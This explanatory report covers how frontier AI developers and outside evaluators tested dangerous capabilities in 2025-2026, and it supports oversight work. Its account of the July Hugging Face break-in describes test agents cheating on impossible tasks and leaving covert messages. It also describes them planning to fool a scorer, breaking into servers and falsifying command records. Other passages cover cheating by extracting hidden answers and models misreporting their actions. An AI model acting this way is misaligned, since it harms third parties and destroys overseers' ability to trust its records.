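| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The statistical uncertainty and number of runs |
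| Baseline | 5 | The qualifications of the people in the comparison group |
| Interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, if a hypothetical model scored 47% on 200 questions, a report that gave only this figure would get nothing for statistical uncertainty. It would get half a point if it added a 95% confidence interval, here about 40% to 54%, and the full point if it also gave the number of runs. Some criteria apply only to tests graded by people and others only to tests graded by a model, so the maximum score varies.

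STREAM measures how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for accurately describing a badly flawed test.

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues published their comparison of the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with the standard. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, then all three settled any differences and invited the companies to comment. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly.

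Individual tests scored lower than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the companies gave example questions, described its elicitation in full, or said what concrete results would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission was also one of Stein-Perlman's main complaints.

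Leaving out a detail can hide a real change in ability. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question had one correct choice, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which requires selecting every correct choice, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used but not how the format might affect the result, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

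The comparison was done by people who had helped write the standard, and it covers only three reports, which were among the most detailed of their time. They acknowledge that others might score some criteria differently. They had the impression that companies' reports were becoming more detailed.

### Readings of the 2026 system cards

Nobody seems to have published a similar STREAM comparison of the main 2026 system cards, so the evidence comes mostly from individual readers. It suggests that companies now explain some results much better, but that several of the old faults remain.

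The GPT-6 Astra card, with its published biology thresholds, is one improvement. Mowshowitz found it clear why OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical in biology, and he accepted the Critical rating for hacking. Some less prominent reports also give useful detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's maximum output length, the number of runs (three) and the names of the three AI models that graded some answers. Meta, which had published no results from its dangerous-capability tests of Llama 4 in 2025, describes its tests and reports refusal rates in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

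Astra's results on automated AI research have the same fault that Stein-Perlman found in 2025. OpenAI compared at least one score with a threshold, but Mowshowitz could not tell from the section how worrying the improvements were or what level would require a response.

Refusals still make scores hard to interpret. With refusals counted as correct, some of Astra's biology scores jumped, but OpenAI attributed the increase mostly to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often than earlier models.

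Companies also don't always publish tests of the exact system they release. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to the blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. A later update to the post added that Pro was probably the same model with extra computing time. OpenAI had earlier called tests of the ordinary GPT-5 "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro, but it still tested GPT-5 Pro separately in biology because the extra computing could raise scores and GPT-5 was near the High threshold.

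Anthropic has become more open about what it can't rule out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the case for keeping some newer Claude models below its higher biology threshold "less clear". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026), a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, makes a similar point about autonomy. In one test, the model made a program 427 times faster, when the threshold was 100 times. To check whether Opus 4.6 had deliberately done badly in its dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic had a model grade a sample of 1,000 transcripts. Anthropic called this check "lightweight", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

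Critics can also make their conclusions hard to disprove. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of one set of OpenAI's tests, and Astra never did. Mowshowitz found Astra's result alarming, because a model that knew it would be caught might behave well only for the test. Another writer, Isaac King, objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news. Mowshowitz replied that he would have welcomed a fall of up to about 50% to 75% and been suspicious only of a larger one. That range makes his view easier to test, although he gave it after seeing the result.

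### Withholding details on security grounds

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A test question about a pathogen or a description of a successful jailbreak might teach an attacker something. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data.

But these reasons don't explain most of the gaps. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of test runs, the experts' average score or the result that would have worried the company. Example questions are more sensitive, but in 2024 OpenAI published one with the dangerous parts removed. Elicitation methods might help attackers, and Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also keep them secret for commercial reasons.

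STREAM lets a company withhold sensitive details without losing marks if it gives the details to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. Bowen and colleagues similarly propose that companies share their full methods and results with government AI safety institutes, which would then write public summaries. This would largely answer the security objection if the reviewers saw enough to make an informed judgement.

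In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They propose three standard levels of access, from using the model with minimal information about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information. Reviewers' statements would be much more useful if they included the level of access, because someone who has only sent prompts to a model can't vouch for how well the company drew out its abilities.

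Safeguards make it even harder for outsiders to check models. In June 2026 several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, including every prompt on one benchmark. Outsiders who can use only the public version therefore can't measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

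## Testing and review by independent bodies

Some outside bodies get access to much more than the public version of a model. People often call all their work auditing, but it includes three separate jobs. Outsiders could run their own tests on Heron, the invented model that scored 47% on a troubleshooting quiz. They could read the developer's tests and judge whether the results support the developer's conclusion. Or they could check whether the developer followed its own policy, for example by adding the safeguards it had promised for a model this capable.

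The table covers the four companies that report the most. It shows which of these checks each is publicly known to have received by early December 2026.

| Company | Tests of its models | Reviews of its own tests or reports | Audits of compliance with its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, METR, SecureBio | METR, on several risk reports | None found |
| OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Outside assessors, on one open-weight model | None found |
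| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis, METR | None found | None found |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, Handshake AI, METR | Advisers who helped interpret and validate biology results | None found |

Reviews are much rarer than tests. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of the dangerous-capability tests on nine companies' flagship models and found no mention of any. OpenAI's one clear example concerns gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025. OpenAI had trained a copy to perform dangerous tasks, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed the training process in response to some suggestions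 and gave reasons for rejecting others.

Nobody seems to have audited a leading company's compliance with its safety framework. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, it stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would embed outside evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. A team from METR has begun to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SB 315, an Illinois measure, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

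Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Anthropic's current policy illustrates the difficulty. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test named in its policy, but if the policy asks only for a strong argument that the risk is under control, the auditor has to judge that argument, which is closer to reviewing than auditing.

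### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body like CAISI, and both have tested OpenAI's models for hacking ability. METR focuses on automated AI research and loss of control, Apollo Research on deception and sandbagging, SecureBio on biology, and Irregular on hacking. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms on which these bodies work from system cards and a survey of the companies.

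| Terms | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least restricted access | Pre-release versions, with the model's reasoning visible | Helpful-only or base model | Safety filters switched off | Helpful-only or base model |
| Longest continuous access | Not stated | Between two and three weeks | Between two and three weeks | Not stated |
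| Query limits | Not stated | Above customers' limits, but capped | Above customers' limits, but capped, or set case by case | Above customers' limits, but capped |
| Payment | Not stated | Offered to all evaluators | Yes | Not stated |
| Publication | After company review, with possible redactions | Pre-release results need company approval | Company publishes its own summary | Not stated |
| Timing | Not stated | After broad internal deployment | Not stated | Before broad internal deployment |

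Google DeepMind switched off its filters for outside evaluators but did not report giving them a helpful-only version of the model, meaning one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusals may therefore have lowered the model's scores in the outside tests as well as in the company's own.

All the stated periods are shorter than the 20 business days considered suitable for most risks under the European Commission's code. SecureBio, for example, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and got updated versions of the model on 6 November. It delivered its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, so only the preliminary findings left it much time to make changes.

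Short access also makes evaluators rely on what the company tells them. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran only a few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

OpenAI has published extracts from the contracts it uses to control what evaluators publish. Evaluators may use their findings in non-commercial research, but they need written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. The model's outputs and even the contract terms are confidential under the contracts. OpenAI says it reviews publications for accuracy and confidentiality. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its communications and legal teams had to approve the summary by METR (2026). Once a model is public, evaluators can test the released version and publish without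 permission, but by then they can no longer influence the decision to release it.

OpenAI says the government institutes sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. They can still get unusually deep access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. With that information, an evaluator can look for weak points directly instead of guessing where they are from responses to prompts alone.

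### Testing before or after staff use the model

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after broad internal deployment. Meta said that outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal deployment. The timing matters because some harms can happen before a public release. A thief could steal the weights from the company's computers, or a misaligned model could sabotage the research it was helping with. Late results can still delay a release, but by then the model has been in internal use for weeks. Meta's order is safer, although each company decides what counts as "broad".

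One remedy is to test companies' internal models at regular intervals, whether or not a release is planned. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company shared its most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

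The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could drop out without the public knowing it had taken part, even if its results were alarming.

### When outsiders agree with the company

Outside results often agree with the company's own, but this agreement adds less support when the evaluator has little separate evidence. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of its research was in line with existing trends, and reported that METR's findings were consistent with this. But METR had worked mainly from Anthropic's information, so if Anthropic's benchmark scores were misleading, both assessments could be wrong.

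The UK institute's latest hacking results are stronger confirmation, because the institute used its own test. Its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, tests whether a model can mount novel attacks on a well-defended company. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12. These results support OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6 Astra its most serious cyber rating. Irregular, however, had not seen GPT-6 Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. The institute and Irregular may both be right, since "hardened" can describe very different defences.

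Outsiders are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended task. METR also drew on a little evidence from Anthropic. As more tests become too easy, this dependence on the company will probably grow.

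### When outsiders find something new

SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests and on separate classifiers to block those that get through. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of Astra rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, which previous models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the weakness, but it would have mattered if an attacker had found a way past the classifiers.

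METR's main finding about GPT-5.6 Sol was that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and scored the runs with cheating. The high rate of cheating therefore made a standard capability score hard to interpret, and was also worrying in itself.

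Reviewers who read a company's private evidence can find faults that no test of the model would reveal. METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk since 2025, beginning with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In spring 2026, METR examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

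The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have had to give the same answer. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that one of them had never directly said so, which METR learned only from its correspondence with Anthropic. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, which could skew the results in one direction.

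METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about the evidence in the 2025 system cards, but METR had seen some of the private evidence. The review did not cover the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where METR lacks expertise.

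By November, METR was less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought that the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR estimated AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. METR's estimate may not measure quite the same thing, but it is too uncertain to rule out a doubling. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected.

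Readers cannot settle the dispute for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

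### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

Critics often object that an evaluator cannot be independent of a company that pays it. OpenAI replies that no payment depends on an evaluator's results, and Google DeepMind says it has measures to ensure the same. This rules out paying for a good result, but an evaluator may still fear losing its next contract. For example, if an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one company, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work from 10% to 30%, the report costs the evaluator an expected 12% of its income (0.2 × 0.6), even though the company pays the agreed fee in full.

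OpenAI lists CAISI, the UK institute and METR as evaluators with no financial ties to it, although it gives free use of its models to any evaluator that needs it. The list leaves out Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Yet SecureBio reported the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed them, so evaluators that aren't on the list can still report problems. That is only one case, and it ended well for OpenAI. Outsiders can't know how many less flattering findings have stayed private, because OpenAI must approve publications about unreleased models.

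METR's experience suggests that refusing payment does not solve the problem either. METR tested Anthropic's models without payment, but it still needs the companies to give it access. In its report on the four companies, METR admits that the need for good relations affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.

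Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

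METR's November findings are some evidence against the first of these charges. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, or that the company had removed most of the best evidence. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't make Anthropic act on its warnings.

The right to publish may therefore protect independence more than the source of an evaluator's money does. METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. During the spring review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not and made no redactions. In the autumn, METR described only a right for Anthropic to redact private information, and METR could tell readers if it had done so. An evaluator with these terms can publish embarrassing findings even if the company pays it, which an unpaid evaluator subject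 to a veto may be unable to do.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to explain what their company knows. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees can do this. The company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

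*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's and Wang's accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR *was* his job. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

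In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns to a news site about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They also said the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up.

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR, and it has not disclosed what each person did.

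Without those details, outsiders can't tell which side is right. The accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator in good faith. Whether that would justify dismissal depends on what the person shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish such details about former staff, but without them current staff have to guess what they may share, and cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less.

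Outside testing at OpenAI continued after the dismissals. Less than three weeks after the letter appeared, SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without biological safeguards. That kind of access can continue under a contract even if employees become less willing to talk. An investigation like METR's, which depended on employees explaining what had happened, would become much harder to do.

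## What companies did when tests raised concerns

The best sign that a company's testing matters is a costly decision that it would probably not have made without the test results. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such decisions in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for caution may appeal to investors and regulators.

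### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those companies used the model to look for flaws in their own software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

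Some people suspected a marketing motive, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also tells customers how powerful it is. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden".

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claims against the public evidence. It separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the scepticism came from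 confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. An early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the companies in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for far more searching than usual, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage at finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

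The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently and also found an improvement over earlier models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The model completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Test results are the best explanation for the restriction. The jump in ability was real, and giving up sales of its strongest model would have been an expensive way for Anthropic to advertise. Government pressure seems less likely, because Anthropic announced the restriction together with the model rather than after complaints from officials.

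Commercial interest better explains why Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale two months later, on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the dangerous ability remained, but Anthropic was now willing to rely on filters to block it. Its tests can explain why Fable 5 needed filters, but not why it had to go on sale in June. The delay still had some value because it gave the Glasswing companies two months to fix flaws before anyone else could try to get past the filters.

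### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI paused training in August both because GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking and because of the July attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to separate the two causes. OpenAI says it stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack to secure its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios, so OpenAI risked losing ground to a rival. OpenAI still released Astra two days after rating it Critical, so the test result changed the timetable and the safeguards but did not stop the release.

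OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as reported by Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly. Both tests measure behaviour, so the decision is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability testing.

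The test results explain why OpenAI dropped this model. Government pressure may help explain why the company was so strict, since another incident would have seriously harmed it. California's attorney general had announced an investigation of OpenAI that month and served it with a subpoena two days after the cancellation. Sometime after the July attack, a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

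The cancellation had a real but limited commercial cost, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later. Customers also wouldn't have wanted a model that misreported its work. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

### Releases without the promised ratings

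OpenAI has also released models without publishing risk ratings that it had promised. In May 2026 it issued a Frontier Governance Framework, which California law requires. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not include these ratings. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

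OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about most. The company did test how its models behave, so the allegation is mainly about missing ratings. The test results don't explain the omission, and neither does government pressure, since the law pushed the company to publish. OpenAI has not given a clear reason, and the omission may have been neglect.

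### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a dangerous-capability evaluation caused harm. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real software flaws. In each task, a model has to exploit a given flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the scores would show the models' full ability.

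Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack in the default set-up, which would leave about 270 to 360 impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents (copies of a model working on their own with software tools) that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

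OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. But the agents shared access to Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and discovered they could leave messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so submitting the flags would have worked. Instead the agents organised a search for a way to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked.

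On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be useful and because they were inclined to help their peers.

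The agents also learned to falsify the records that testers rely on. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent had run at least one command while making a different one appear in the record. All the examples METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. The agents' written reasoning suggested that the falsification was meant to deceive the scorer, not people. In either case, falsified transcripts are a problem for a company that reads them to check whether a model cheated or deliberately did badly.

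OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, which it lists in its own technical report.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for one another during training, and eventually reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
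| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, found the intrusion and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way to leave messages and to reach the internet | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 10–13 July | Obtained credentials and attacked Hugging Face | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at first that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. METR investigated how the agents behaved but not how well OpenAI's safeguards or response worked, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

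### When the test is the danger

Switching off safeguards is normally good practice in a capability test, but here it also removed a layer of protection against a model that was highly capable at hacking. A company needs to contain a model securely enough for its level of ability, but it runs the test to find out what that level is. It can partly address this problem by starting with fewer agents and easier tasks, then strengthening the containment as scores rise.

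A company can also turn off the safeguards that block a model while keeping the ones that monitor it. OpenAI did this in a later test of Astra, running its safeguards in "observation-only mode". OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, using that monitoring in the July test could have alerted staff without lowering the scores.

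OpenAI now requires new models to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of how they behave, before staff can use them internally, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. This improves on testing only before release, since the research model behind most of the attack was never going to be released. But it would not have prevented everything, because the agents first left messages for one another in May, during training. Monitoring therefore has to begin before a model is ready for a formal test.

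Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes from test environments similar to OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Outside evaluators need secure test environments too. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

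### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

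No court has yet ruled on these claims, and the two sides' accounts differ on at least one important point, which is how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it.

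An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI did invite METR in and gave it more than a thousand transcripts, which makes a general policy of concealment seem unlikely. But a company could share this much about one famous incident while disclosing little about dozens of others.

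The state wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties could reach $400,000, about as much as METR spent on computing credits during its six-day investigation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person it found OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. The court order would probably matter more than the fines because it could dictate how OpenAI runs its tests.

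### What the law requires

Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53, the state's law for frontier developers, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the reports go to a state office, not to the public.

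SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts evaluations designed to bring out such deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in many respects. In Europe, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

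| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Testing and disclosure | A public safety framework, a summary of risk assessments with each new model, and regular summaries to the state on risks from internal use | A public safety framework and reports on new models | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, and a report to the EU's AI Office |
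| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

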